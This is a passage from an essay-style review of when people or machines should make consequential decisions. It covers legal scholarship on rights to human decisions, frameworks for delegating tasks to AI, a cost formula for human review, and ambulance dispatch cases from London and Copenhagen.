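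A machine can also be worth using without sharing people's values exactly. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) compares it to a financial adviser who charges fees that clients would rather not pay. Many people still let the adviser invest their savings because they gain more from the adviser's skill than they lose to the conflict of interest. The paper examines when an AI system's values are close enough to its user's to justify similar trust, and finds that a mismatch limits what people should delegate even to a more capable machine. On this view, Johnson's objection is a reason to estimate the harm from mismatched values rather than a reason never to delegate. That harm can be harder to estimate than an adviser's fees, which clients can read on a statement, because a hospital may not know how its program weighs a longer life against a more comfortable one.

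### Huq on the right to a human decision

European data protection law gives people a limited right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, those made without meaningful human involvement. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) looked for a justification for such a right and did not find one. He considered only government decisions to grant benefits or coerce people, in fields such as welfare and bail that have enough past cases for a machine to learn from. He also pointed out that people are involved in every machine decision, since they choose the machine's data and aim. A right to a human decision is therefore meaningful only if it requires a person to judge the case after the machine has classified it.

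Huq cited evidence that machines often make fewer errors overall than people on tasks that both can do, which weakens the case for keeping decisions with humans on grounds of accuracy. American courts do not guarantee that each verdict will be correct either. They offer a procedure with a tolerable rate of error, and even proof beyond reasonable doubt allows some wrongful convictions. Huq was more troubled by errors that fall mainly on one race or sex, but he argued that human decisions can be skewed in the same way and contain more errors as well.

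Some people want to take part in a decision for its own sake, or think a human hearing shows more respect. Huq doubted this, at least where officials handle cases in bulk. A welfare claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and perhaps dislikes her, and she might find a machine less humiliating. Huq also thought the hope for mercy was a poor basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to mercy. That is true, but Henderson and Brennan-Marquez want someone to have the power to show mercy, not a guarantee that he will use it.

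Huq gives the most attention to the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom the data scientist Cathy O'Neil had written about. An automated background check wrongly flagged Taylor, so she lost federal housing assistance. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into the result. It seems obvious that everyone in her position should have access to such a person.

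Huq replied that applicants whom the machine has rightly refused would appeal too, and he called such an applicant Elizabeth Taylor. Whether people appeal may depend more on their money and education than on the merits of their case, and the reviewer cannot easily tell who is a Catherine and who is an Elizabeth. Mistakes in Elizabeth's favour also harm others, because the benefit she receives could have gone to someone in need, and a wrongly released defendant may commit a violent crime. In one study he cited, probation officers who overrode a prediction tool made the system less accurate overall. If the records are bad, he argued, the government should correct them for everyone, and rescuing applicants one at a time may delay that.

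This is a good argument against letting officials follow their hunches, but it is less convincing in Taylor's case, because her problem was a false record. Checking a record's accuracy is a different task from predicting whether someone will reoffend, and the probation study does not show that people are bad at checking records. Huq accepted that some checking of decisions afterwards is warranted, so he could presumably support a right to have one's records corrected, which would have been enough for Taylor.

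Other justifications concern how a state should behave. One is that it owes people reasons. Huq observed that police often stop people in the street, and the Supreme Court declines to hear cases, without giving any. He also argued that a program does have reasons behind it, supplied by its designers. Another justification is that the state owes each person a judgment based on her own conduct instead of statistics about people like her. Huq thought this was partly right, and adapted an example from the philosopher Martin Smith to show which part.

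If a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time, its owner can reasonably believe, while out, that it is blue now. A friend who sees the blue screen has a different kind of evidence, because she would have seen another colour if the screen had been one. Huq thought the owner's statistical evidence was good enough for predictions, much as governments rely on population-wide figures when they require vaccinations. It is a poor basis for blaming anyone for a past act. If courts punished people because most people like them are guilty, they would also punish innocent people in the same group, who would then have less reason to stay innocent. Huq thought this objection did not apply to most government uses of machine learning, because they involve prediction.

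Huq also considered the effects on society. Having to involve a person can slow a government down, and he allowed that this might be a reason to keep humans involved in drone strikes, which could otherwise multiply. Human involvement might also guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or limit the power of those who own the machines. But he saw no reason to rely on individual complaints for this when governments can audit the machines and break up concentrations of power directly.

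Huq therefore proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one made by a tool that does not rely on flawed data, meets the usual industry standards, and respects fair procedure, privacy and equality. Statisticians use "calibrated" more narrowly, for a predictor whose stated probabilities match how often things happen. If it gives a group of patients a 10% chance of dying in surgery, about 10% of them die. A predictor that gave every patient the average risk would be calibrated, but it would not help a surgeon judge the risk to a particular patient. Huq's wider sense is closer to what a patient or a defendant would want, although he left most of the details for later work.

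Huq still excluded machines from decisions where there is too little data or nothing measurable to predict, and critics have made that complaint about software that scores teachers. He also excluded decisions with an ethical element, which he thought machines could not make well in the foreseeable future. He called these limits technical, so a better machine could in principle overcome them. But he found an ethical element in much of what courts decide, so in practice he would leave many trials to humans, as people who hold the first view would.

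### From a right to a duty

In *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese endorsed Huq's analysis, which he read as saying that people should be able to insist on better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. He predicted that society might eventually replace calls for human decisions with calls for a right to machine ones. He noted that eBay offers buyers and sellers a fully automated way to settle disputes, and that people who use it are more inclined to return to the site than people who never had a dispute. This is good evidence about disputes over second-hand goods but weaker evidence about what people would want if they stood to lose their home or their liberty, although those who now wait years for an agency to decide might well prefer a machine.

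Coglianese and Hefter (2022), in *From Negative to Positive Algorithm Rights*, offer DNA analysis, breathalysers and radar speed detectors as a historical precedent. People were suspicious of all three when governments began to use them, but in time claimed a right to their use. These tools take measurements, however, and people still decide how to act on them. A DNA test may show whose blood was on the knife, but a court decides what follows. The precedent therefore supports letting machines analyse the facts, but not letting them select the action.

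Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, goes further. Where AI outperforms people, she argues, there should be a right to demand it and a duty to use it, and in some circumstances the law should forbid humans to intervene. She finds it strange that lawmakers insist most on human control where the stakes are highest, since that is where better decisions would do the most good. She would compare humans and machines on six points:

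- current performance
- how many people each can serve
- how well others can understand their decisions
- how easily others can trace their failures
- prospects for improvement
- who is liable

Lobel's best example comes from aviation, where aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on, so pilots have to give up the controls in riskier conditions. She also approved of the California governor's veto of a 2023 bill that would have required a human safety driver in self-driving trucks, because she thought human intervention could make the trucks less safe. The bill's supporters also wanted to protect about 60,000 truckers' jobs. Lobel takes job losses seriously but wants governments to deal with them separately, for example through retraining and welfare, so that they do not confuse the question of safety.

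The law already expects people to take due care and to keep up with the state of the art in safety, and Lobel would build on that. By her reasoning, a hospital that ignored a program known to save lives could be as much at fault as one that ignored a proven drug. But if every hospital had to use the same program, its mistakes would affect every patient, and no hospitals would be left to show how patients do without it. Autopilots also have an unusually clear job, since everyone agrees what holding an altitude means. Lobel limits her argument to decisions with agreed goals, but she extends it to criminal justice and child welfare, where people disagree about the goals.

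### Who says what is better

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), the privacy scholars Solove and Matsumi criticize what they call the "Awful Human Argument", that machines will decide better because people decide badly. They object to it for decisions about people and mostly leave aside factories, farms and driverless cars, so little of their criticism applies to the depot.

Before anyone can show that a machine decides better, somebody has to choose what counts as better. Solove and Matsumi point out that there can be a correct answer to whether a defendant committed a crime, but not necessarily to how long he should spend in prison, because that depends on what punishment is for. A program can estimate how likely he is to reoffend, but it cannot settle how much that estimate should matter. The sentence also affects whether he reoffends, since his fellow prisoners and any training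 he gets inside may change what he does after release. Similarly, a law school that used a program to find applicants who will pass the bar exam and earn high salaries would overlook those who want to become journalists or represent the poor.

Moor and Huq can reply that they leave these choices to people. A legislature could decide what punishment is for and how much each purpose counts, and then find out who serves those purposes best. But legislators often disagree, and they leave judges to weigh the purposes case by case. Replacing the judges with a program would force somebody to set the weights in advance. That might be an improvement, because voters could see them and object. Solove and Matsumi are less sure. They suggest that inconsistent decisions may reflect a society's real ambivalence, and they think inconsistent bias does less harm than bias that a machine applies to everyone.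 Against this, Huq reports that the gaps between judges' sentences widened sharply after the Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, so a defendant's sentence depended more on which judge they got.

Solove and Matsumi also warn that measurable factors will crowd out the rest. They cite the political scientist James Scott, who described how institutions simplify things in order to measure them and then lose sight of whatever they left out. In the surgeon's case, a program could easily use the width of the patient's artery but might have no place for his hatred of hospitals. This was a serious problem for the scoring tools they mostly had in mind, but it is less serious for a language model, which can read the nurse's notes or a transcript of the man talking about his wishes. Developers still need something to test the model against, though, and they will probably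 choose what hospitals already record, such as whether patients are alive after thirty days. Even a model given everything the man said could still recommend whatever improves thirty-day survival.

People take shortcuts too, as Solove and Matsumi acknowledge, and often rely on a number when a judgment is hard. An unmeasured factor also isn't always worth keeping in a decision. An official who relies on a feeling he can't put into words may be responding to something important about the applicant or to something irrelevant, such as her accent.

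Their remaining objection is that human failings prove nothing about machines, because machines decide in a fundamentally different way. The comparison, they write, is "apples and oranges, not rotten apples to fresh ones". Evidence that judges are biased doesn't show whether a particular program is fair, and a program trained on those judges' records may have learned their bias.

Careful defenders of the view that whoever decides better should decide agree that somebody has to test the machine on the task itself. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, describe human judgment as a kind of algorithm, and tell officials to adopt a digital one only where it would demonstrably improve on the status quo. In *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), a short version of the article, they add that officials need not promise perfection, because the human process is imperfect too. Woods,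 in *Robophobia*, thinks that people more often make the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine for its flaws without asking whether it does better than the present method. Moor also required a test, and worried that economic pressure would stop people from asking for it. A hospital that has already paid for a program, and dismissed the staff who used to do the work, has little reason to look for evidence against it.

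Even a fair test compares only the available deciders, and sometimes nobody should be making the decision in its present form. Solove and Matsumi argue that much of what is wrong with sentencing comes from the law itself, in how it defines reoffending and how much it lets the risk count. If a forecast of future crimes should not lengthen a sentence at all, it does not matter who forecasts best. An accurate program could even make the practice harder to abolish by making it look scientific.

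## The view that the features of a decision, not its field, set the line

On the third view, people should sort decisions by their own features rather than by field, because a single field contains many kinds of decision. In surgery, somebody chooses whether to operate on the 79-year-old, on which day and in which theatre, how much blood to keep ready, and where to cut. Few people would object if a program booked the theatre. In dispatch, the depot's program assigns parcels to vans, but the company might also use it to choose which drivers to dismiss for late deliveries.

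Even people who want humans in charge of a whole field distinguish between decisions within it. In *When AI Sees, Yet Cannot Judge*, Truscott (2025) argues that health care must remain human-led because a patient's tone or silence may never be recorded in the data, and because somebody has to explain a harmful decision to the person it harmed. But he also tells hospital leaders that "Not every decision needs a human. Some must have one," and leaves them to work out which decisions those are.

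### Seven features

Lists of the relevant features differ. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists eleven characteristics of a task, though some, such as computing cost, have little to do with whether a person should decide. Seven features matter most to the dispute over life-and-death decisions: the stakes, reversibility, the clarity of the standard, the time available, volume, the ability to appeal, and consent.

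The stakes of a decision are how much harm a wrong choice would do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, uses the stakes to contrast an agent that carries out financial transactions with one that summarises internal meetings. The common view relies almost entirely on the stakes. But a harmful mistake is harmful whoever makes it, so high stakes are a reason to find the best decider and don't determine whether that is a person.

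Reversibility is a separate matter, since a decision can be trivial but permanent. Tomašev and colleagues' examples of irreversible actions include deleting a database and sending an email, whereas someone can always throw away a draft. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic examined almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model classified the actions. Nearly half were in software engineering, where people can usually undo a change, so the share could be much higher in other fields. Some decisions are reversible only for a while. The hospital can reverse its refusal to operate on the man only until his artery bursts.

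Moor treated the clarity of the standard as a single range from clear to fuzzy. Tomašev and colleagues split it into verifiability and subjectivity. Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result, which is very easy for a computer-checked proof. Subjectivity is how far success depends on preference, as it does with the design of a logo. A decision can be objective and still hard to verify. For example, the man's artery either would or would not have burst within a year, but once the surgeon has repaired it, nobody can find out.

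Two decisions about the same operation on the same patient can allow different amounts of time. If a man has an artery at risk of bursting, he and his surgeon can take weeks to decide whether to operate. Once it bursts, she has minutes, and a rule that made her wait for a committee would in effect let him die. A rule based only on field would have to treat both decisions alike despite this difference.

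Volume limits how much people can check. If a manager spent one minute on each of the depot's four thousand parcels, the check would take almost 67 hours, and the vans leave every morning. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, and suggests this may be partly because approving every step becomes less practical as the steps multiply. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight is impractical at scale, and suggests that people approve only certain actions, including high-stakes, irreversible and unusual ones, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. The depot manager would then check only the few unusual routes. High volume also makes a machine easier to test, because the depot has thousands of results by evening, while a hospital may need years to collect a few hundred.

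If people can appeal, a machine can make the first decision and a person can review only the contested cases. This works only if those affected learn of the decision and an appeal can still change the outcome. Appeals may work for a refused parking permit, but a patient who needs an operation this week may die before the hearing. Huq's objection applies here too, since the people who appeal are not always the ones who were wronged.

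Consent matters because people may hand over decisions about themselves that nobody else may hand over for them. IMDA would let users set their own limits, for example by requiring an agent to ask before it spends more than a certain amount. A patient can choose the program's judgment over the surgeon's, but a defendant has no such choice, and the pedestrian in front of a driverless taxi never agreed to its software. The patient's consent would mean little if the hospital had already dismissed the surgeons who could give a second opinion.

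### Combining them

The features often conflict. Booking operating theatres, for instance, is frequent and reversible, but a bad booking can delay an urgent patient. One solution is to combine the features in a table, as *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, does. It rates a task by how well defined it is, how easily people can check the output, how bad an error would be, and how well the AI has done on that type of task. The ratings determine a default tier of autonomy, with 4 as the highest. An AI with a mature record on a clear, easily checked task gets Tier 4 if errors matter little, but only Tier 2 if they could cause serious legal, financial or safety problems. An AI can earn a better rating only through evidence from lower tiers, so even one that excels at other tasks starts a new type of task as unproven, and it is restricted if errors would be grave.

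The Canadian federal government uses a points score to determine whether a human must make the final decision. Departments that want to automate a decision about a member of the public must fill in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The single question about the kind of decision and the line of business is worth at most 8 points, so the field has very little effect on the total. The total places the system on one of four levels. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes the effects of decisions at the lowest level as "reversible and brief" and those at the highest as "irreversible and perpetual". A system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher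 ones.

Adding up points can understate serious risks. The questions about impact, which cover areas such as rights, health and reversibility, are worth 52 points. A system with the worst possible score on all of them and no points elsewhere would have 31% of the total, so the tool would rate it as having "moderate impact" and not require a human. Any real system that dangerous would pick up points elsewhere, but perhaps not enough to change that result. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, proves that however an average is weighted, a system that fails completely on one critical measure can outscore one that does moderately well on all of them. The paper instead sets a separate maximum error rate for each critical item, which a good average cannot offset.

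### Schneier's division between facts and values

Some people think the clarity of the standard should count for more than all the other features. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *How to Define the Enduring Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, divides decisions into those based on facts and those based on judgment. If an AI were demonstrably better than a doctor at reading a test for cancer, he writes, "you would take the AI in a second". Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, and he expects the best AI eventually to beat both humans and human-machine teams on such questions. He compares this to chess, where humans were once best, then a good human with a good computer beat either alone, and now the best computer wins.

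Schneier thinks questions of value will probably remain with humans because they have no single right answer. His examples are what immigration policy a country should have and how to weigh one person's right to play music against a neighbour's right to quiet. Once people have settled the rules, machines might apply them and "kick the hard cases back to us". This resembles Moor's rule that people should choose the basic goals, but it leaves more to humans, because neighbours can have a conflict of values even if the country's basic goals never change.

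The chess analogy supports only half of this division. Chess, like checkers, has an agreed winner, so it shows how machines overtake people on questions with agreed answers but is no evidence about questions without them. The division is also harder to apply than the tumour example suggests, because a factual judgment usually includes a choice about which mistakes are worse. A program that reads scans produces something like a probability of cancer, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before the patient has a biopsy. Lowering that threshold catches more cancers but leads to more needless biopsies.

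Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, show how much such a choice can matter. Their program predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for migrating salmon on a given day. They assumed that missing a warm day is 100 times as bad as having an expert review the prediction, and that a false alarm is three times as bad as a review. If the expert is never wrong, the program should send a "safe" prediction for review whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1%, but a "too warm" prediction only when that chance is above 33%. Although the river's temperature is a fact, both thresholds come from a judgment about how much salmon matter compared with experts' time.

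Schneier could reply that people would set the thresholds and the machine would apply them. That seems right, and it means people decide earlier, when one person's choice affects every case. It is less clear how a machine would recognise the hard cases it is supposed to send back. Programs usually refer a case when their confidence in the answer is low, but a case can be factually clear and still be hard. The hospital's program might estimate with high confidence that the 79-year-old has a 10% chance of dying in surgery, and still have no way to detect that the choice is agonising for him because his wife depends on him. Truscott's patient is a similar case, which looks easy to the machine because the silence that makes it hard never reached the data. So a person may need to choose which kinds of case come back, and in surgery the simplest rule might be that the patient always makes the final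 decision.

### The arithmetic

For questions with agreed answers, most of the features affect whether a person would prevent enough harm to justify involving one. Engineers have long treated this as a calculation. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave a test for choosing between a person and a machine to detect faults. It uses how often each would miss a fault or raise a false alarm, how often faults occur, and the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones.

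A simpler version treats all errors alike. If the machine decides alone, the expected cost of a case is the machine's error rate times the cost of an error. If a person reviews the case, the expected cost is the error rate after review times the cost of an error, plus the cost of the review. A case should therefore go to a person if

**(machine error rate − human error rate) × cost of an error > cost of review**

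The numbers in these three examples are illustrations and do not come from any real depot or hospital.

| Example | Machine errs | Human errs | Cost of an error | Cost of review | Left side of the formula | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1% | £30 | £2 | £0.30 | Machine |
| B | 2% | 1% | £50,000 | £100 | £500 | Human |
| C | 2% | 3% | £50,000 | £100 | −£500 | Machine |

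Example A could be the parcels. In a hundred cases, human review prevents one error and saves £30, but the reviews cost £200. In Example B, the reviews cost £10,000 and prevent an error that would have cost £50,000. The machine has the same error rate in both examples, and the human makes fewer errors in both, but human review is worth its cost only in B.

Example C has the same stakes as B, but the human now errs more often than the machine. A hundred reviews cost £10,000 and add an error that costs £50,000. The high stakes that favoured the human in B therefore favour the machine in C, and higher stakes would favour it more. The common view doesn't allow for this result, and neither does *HAIF*'s table, which keeps even a mature AI at Tier 2 when the consequences are grave. A cautious hospital could defend such a cap by arguing that it seldom knows its error rates well. With the costs in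 C, review would be worth paying for if the human erred in fewer than 1.8% of cases, and a hospital would need a great many patients to tell 1.8% from 2%.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* rearranges the same formula to give the accuracy above which reviewing a machine's work stops being worthwhile. This threshold is 100%, minus the error rate that remains after review, minus the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. In Example B it is 100% − 1% − 0.2%, or 98.8%, and the machine is right only 98% of the time, so review is still worthwhile. No single threshold suits every field, because it depends on what an error costs and how good the reviewers are.

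The 2% is also an average. The machine may be nearly certain about most cases and almost guessing on a few, and in Example B only cases where its chance of error is above 1.2% are worth a person's time. Some decisions of one kind can therefore be automated while others of the same kind go to a person. The idea goes back to a rule by the computer scientist C. K. Chow for when a program should decline to answer. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) sets two thresholds, so that only the uncertain cases between them reach a human. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) trains a program to pass cases to an expert and takes the expert's mistakes into account.

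In Yu and colleagues' salmon test, Chow's rule sent 31% of days to a reviewer. Its average loss was 0.42 per day, counting one review as 1, compared with 0.60 for a fully automatic policy and at least 1 for reviewing every day. Such a rule helps only if the reviewer is more accurate than the machine on the cases sent for review, and people may find those cases hard too. In one set of doubtful cases, review improved overall accuracy only if the reviewer was right about 93% of the time or more. The rule also depends on identifying when the machine is likely to be wrong, which may not be possible in unfamiliar conditions. When Yu and colleagues moved the program to ten other river stations, their safeguard against unfamiliar data flagged every case, so people would have had to review them all.

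### The value of being decided by a person

The formula so far counts only errors and money. People who think a human decision is worth something in itself can add a term for it:

**(machine error rate − human error rate) × cost of an error + value of a human decision > cost of review**

In Example C, if that value is more than £600 per case, the human should now decide, because it covers both the extra errors and the cost of the review. People who think some decisions belong to humans and people who think the better decider should decide disagree mainly about how large this value is. For prison sentences and killing in war, the first group would put it so high that no plausible gain in accuracy could outweigh it, and some would refuse to put a price on it at all. Moor, who counted freedom and enjoyment among the things to be weighed, could accept a modest value. For Huq's welfare claimant,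 who might prefer the machine, the value could be negative.

Stating how much accuracy a human decision is worth makes it easier to see what each position gives up. If the errors in Example C were deaths, a hospital that kept the human would be accepting one extra death per hundred patients. People who hold the first view may still think that right for an execution or a war, but few would accept it for reading scans. Those who say a human decision is worth no loss of accuracy would have to agree that a defendant loses nothing if nobody who judged him could understand what prison is.

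Surveys give some evidence that people value human control. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI about 45 possible uses of AI agents. Respondents who feared that automating a task would make it less fulfilling wanted less automation, and many were content for an agent to do most of the work if they kept the final say. But this mostly shows that people value controlling their own affairs. A defendant who wants a human judge wants something different, because he doesn't make the decision either way. In Lubars and Tan's survey, when respondents imagined doing the same task themselves, they agreed on how much of it to hand over barely more often than chance would predict. So when a decision affects only one person, it makes sense to let that person decide how much human control is worth.

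Some arguments for keeping decisions with humans depend on how many decisions are automated in total, so they can't be captured by assigning a value to each case. The power of soldiers or officials to refuse an order depends on how many of them are left. Replacing one soldier with a machine barely reduces that power, but replacing all of them ends it. Weizenbaum's fear about what machine therapy would do to a culture is similar, because a few thousand sessions would probably change nothing. Someone who valued each case separately could approve every step towards an outcome that they would have rejected as a whole.

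### What the formula cannot handle

The formula requires error rates, but when standards are fuzzy, people don't agree on what counts as an error. If the surgeon operates and the man spends his last two years in pain, his children may still disagree about whether she was wrong. The hospital could count deaths within thirty days instead, but that wouldn't measure whether operating was the right decision. Comparing the machine with a panel of experts would measure how well it imitates them.

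People also dispute the costs. Examples B and C put the cost of an error at £50,000, but an insurer, a patient and his widow would probably all choose different figures, and below £10,000 the review in B would cost more than it saves. Yu and colleagues call their cost ratio illustrative and tried values from 1 to 500 for a missed warm day. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends that organisations estimate such costs or set them through a documented policy process. Other people can then at least see the value judgment and object to it. The formula also treats the machine as free, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that where the consequences are serious, monitoring an AI closely can cost so much that a human is cheaper.

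A rare disaster can reverse the answer without appearing in any test. Suppose the machine in Example C also has a one-in-100,000 chance, in each case, of a failure that would cost £100 million and that no human would cause. This adds £1,000 to the expected cost of each decision, which is more than the machine's £600 advantage. To be 95% confident that an error happens less than once in a thousand cases, a tester needs about 2,995 cases in a row without one. For an error rate below one in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000. Both figures assume that the cases are independent, so a tester would need more if the cases were related, like four thousand parcels that one program assigned on one morning.

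The human error rate in the formula is the rate after review, and a person may do worse as a reviewer than when deciding alone. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes what people do instead of simply replacing it, and later evidence on automation bias suggests the change can be large. If the reviewer in Example B examines only one case in ten and approves the rest unread, the error rate falls from 2% to 1.9%, and each £100 review prevents only £50 of expected harm. With these numbers, the reviewer has to examine at least one case in five before the review pays for itself.

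## Do routing and dispatch decide who lives?

Choosing which of two patients gets the only free ambulance is an operational decision, as is assigning parcels to vans. The common view leaves routing and dispatch to machines because they are operational.

### Parcels and couriers

The depot's program has to divide four thousand parcels among thirty vans and put each van's stops in order. It cannot compare every plan, because there are more than 1.3 trillion ways to order just 15 stops, and the vans average 133 parcels each. Programs like this usually start with a rough plan and improve it through small changes, such as moving a parcel to another van or reversing part of a route. They keep a change if it lowers the total cost without overloading a van or keeping a driver out too long.

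Someone at the company has to decide what counts as a cost. If the company charges 50p for each kilometre and £5 for each late parcel, the program will add up to ten kilometres to avoid one late delivery. At £20 per late parcel, it will add up to 40. Nobody needs to approve each assignment, because a bad one costs a few pounds and the manager can see by evening whether the charges were sensible.

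However, a few of the boxes may contain insulin. If the program is given only each box's size and address, and a £5 penalty for each late parcel, it will delay insulin until the next day to save twelve kilometres, just as it would a pair of shoes. The company can prevent this by marking such boxes and forbidding the program to delay them, but somebody has to think of doing so, and that is less likely when the decision is called "routing".

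Meal-delivery and ride-hailing companies use similar software, but theirs chooses which freelance courier or driver gets the next offer. On many platforms it also sets the fee and can suspend the accounts of people with poor ratings. Missing one offer costs a courier a few pounds, about as much as a badly routed parcel costs the depot. But a program that ranked her slightly below her colleagues on every order could halve her income. She might never find out, because she sees only the offers she gets, and a manager who checked the offers one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them. These are decisions about people's livelihoods, which is partly why the European Union has adopted a Platform Work Directive.

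### Ranking emergency calls

An ambulance service decides how urgent each call is and which crew to send, and European Union law classes AI systems that do either as high-risk. In England, the person who answers usually has no clinical training and works through scripted questions. NHS England (2026) explained in a letter to a coroner that each ambulance service chooses between two approved systems, the commercial Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS) and the publicly owned NHS Pathways. The call handler enters the answers, and the system's rules assign the call to one of five national response categories.

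Small differences between these rules can affect who gets chest compressions. If an unconscious patient seems to be breathing, a handler using MPDS times the breaths with the caller's help. Less than four seconds between breaths counts as normal. More than eight seconds counts as agonal breathing, the gasping that can follow a cardiac arrest, and the handler starts giving resuscitation instructions. NHS Pathways sets its limit at ten seconds. On timing alone, a patient who took a breath every nine seconds would get chest compressions in one ambulance service's area but might not in the next. The difference may be smaller in practice, because NHS Pathways also trains handlers to start resuscitation whenever they doubt the breathing is normal.

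The death of Miles Robinson shows two ways ranking can go wrong. Robinson, who was 66 and had kidney and heart failure, began to have chest pains early on 19 December 2022, and his granddaughter called 999 at 3.37 a.m. According to the coroner's report, *Miles Robinson* (Reeves, 2025), the London Ambulance Service was under extreme demand and wrongly put the call in Category 3 instead of Category 2. When Robinson heard how long he would have to wait, he took an Uber to an urgent treatment centre, where his heart stopped as he arrived. He died at 6.36.

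Reeves also criticised the rules themselves. Robinson thought he was having a heart attack, but MPDS had no way to take that into account. Even if the handler makes no mistakes, the chest pain questions place a conscious, breathing patient who reports a heart attack no higher than Category 2. Crews should reach Category 2 patients in 18 minutes on average, and Category 1 patients in seven. Reeves feared that a patient's heart might stop during the wait, with nobody there to call again.

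The coroner accepted that the system needs some rigidity for sound operational reasons. If every reported heart attack went into Category 1, crews would take longer to reach some people who had stopped breathing. When another coroner saw a "gap" between the two categories, NHS England (2026) replied that it had introduced the standards in 2017 after the largest clinical ambulance trials in the world. The inquest into Robinson's death concluded that he died of natural causes, so it did not establish that a faster ambulance would have saved him.

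### London, October 1992

Choosing a crew looks closer to parcel routing, since the obvious rule is to send the nearest free one. In 1992 the London Ambulance Service had a program that applied this rule, but at first it only suggested crews. Staff worked in three divisions with a paper copy of each call, and they overrode the program when it had the wrong location for an ambulance. On 26 October, the service removed the paper copies, rearranged the control room and began using only the program's allocations across all of London at once.

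The program depended on data about where every ambulance was and whether it was free. The data came from radio signals and from buttons that crews pressed, and both often failed. There were radio black spots, and crews forgot to press the buttons in an emergency or took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes how these errors led to more errors. As the program's records became less accurate, it sent several ambulances to one patient and a distant one to another, which left fewer to send elsewhere. It also produced warning messages faster than staff could clear them, and the backlog slowed it down. Patients who were still waiting rang again, and the average time a call rang before being answered peaked at about ten minutes.

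Crews carried fewer patients on each of those two days than on an average October day. The inquiry team concluded that the computer had not failed technically, because "overall the system did what it had been designed to do". It did fail technically on 4 November, when a programming error used up its memory and the backup did not take over. But it was the middle of the night and staff had gone back to using paper alongside the computer, so they switched to a fully manual system with little disruption. The computer did far more harm when it was running and staff could not easily correct it than when it stopped.

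A widely reported claim was that the October breakdown might have led to 20 deaths, and a trade union said the untested computer had directly led to patients dying. The inquiry team answered that only coroners' courts could determine whether a delay had caused a death. Coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not blamed the service for any of them. The team gave no estimate of its own. The coroners' findings do not show that nobody died because of the delays. A coroner has to judge whether a particular patient would have lived if the ambulance had come sooner, which is often impossible to know. Delays across hundreds of calls could therefore have increased deaths without any coroner being able to attribute a single death to them.

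Responsibility for the failure was easier to establish. The inquiry team found that managers had set an impossible timetable, hired a small software company with no experience of such systems, and gone ahead with 81 reported problems unresolved, two of them severe. According to Hansard (1993), the parliamentary record, the Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, admitted that it was "not strictly accurate" to have blamed an excessive number of calls. By then the chief executive had resigned and the chairman was about to leave. An MP quoted the region's general manager as sensing that "no one is in charge". The case still supports Simpson and Müller's view that people are usually to blame when they put an unready machine to work, because people made every decision the inquiry team criticised, even though a machine chose the crews.

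The inquiry team thought the principles were sound and did not want London to give up on computers, but it recommended automating the choice of crew last. Until the information about ambulances was almost perfect, the team thought, software should assist the staff instead of replacing them.

### Software that listens to the call

More recent programs learn from past calls instead of following written rules. Copenhagen's emergency service tested one that listened for cardiac arrests. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) reported the trial, which ran from September 2018 to December 2019, in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. Every second during a call, the program estimated the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. When the estimate passed a threshold, a random number determined whether the dispatcher, a nurse or paramedic,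 saw an alert.

The program processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847. The researchers randomised 5,242 of these and excluded false alarms and some other calls, such as those where someone had already started resuscitation. This left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the 318 arrests for which they saw an alert and 90.5% of the 336 for which they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both groups they took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest, although the program needed only about 1.4.

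There was little room for improvement. The trial counted only arrests that the program had flagged, and dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of those, so the alerts could have added at most 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had planned the size of the trial around a difference of ten. Across all the calls it processed, the program differed more from the dispatchers:

| | Program | Dispatchers |
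|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly left alone | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

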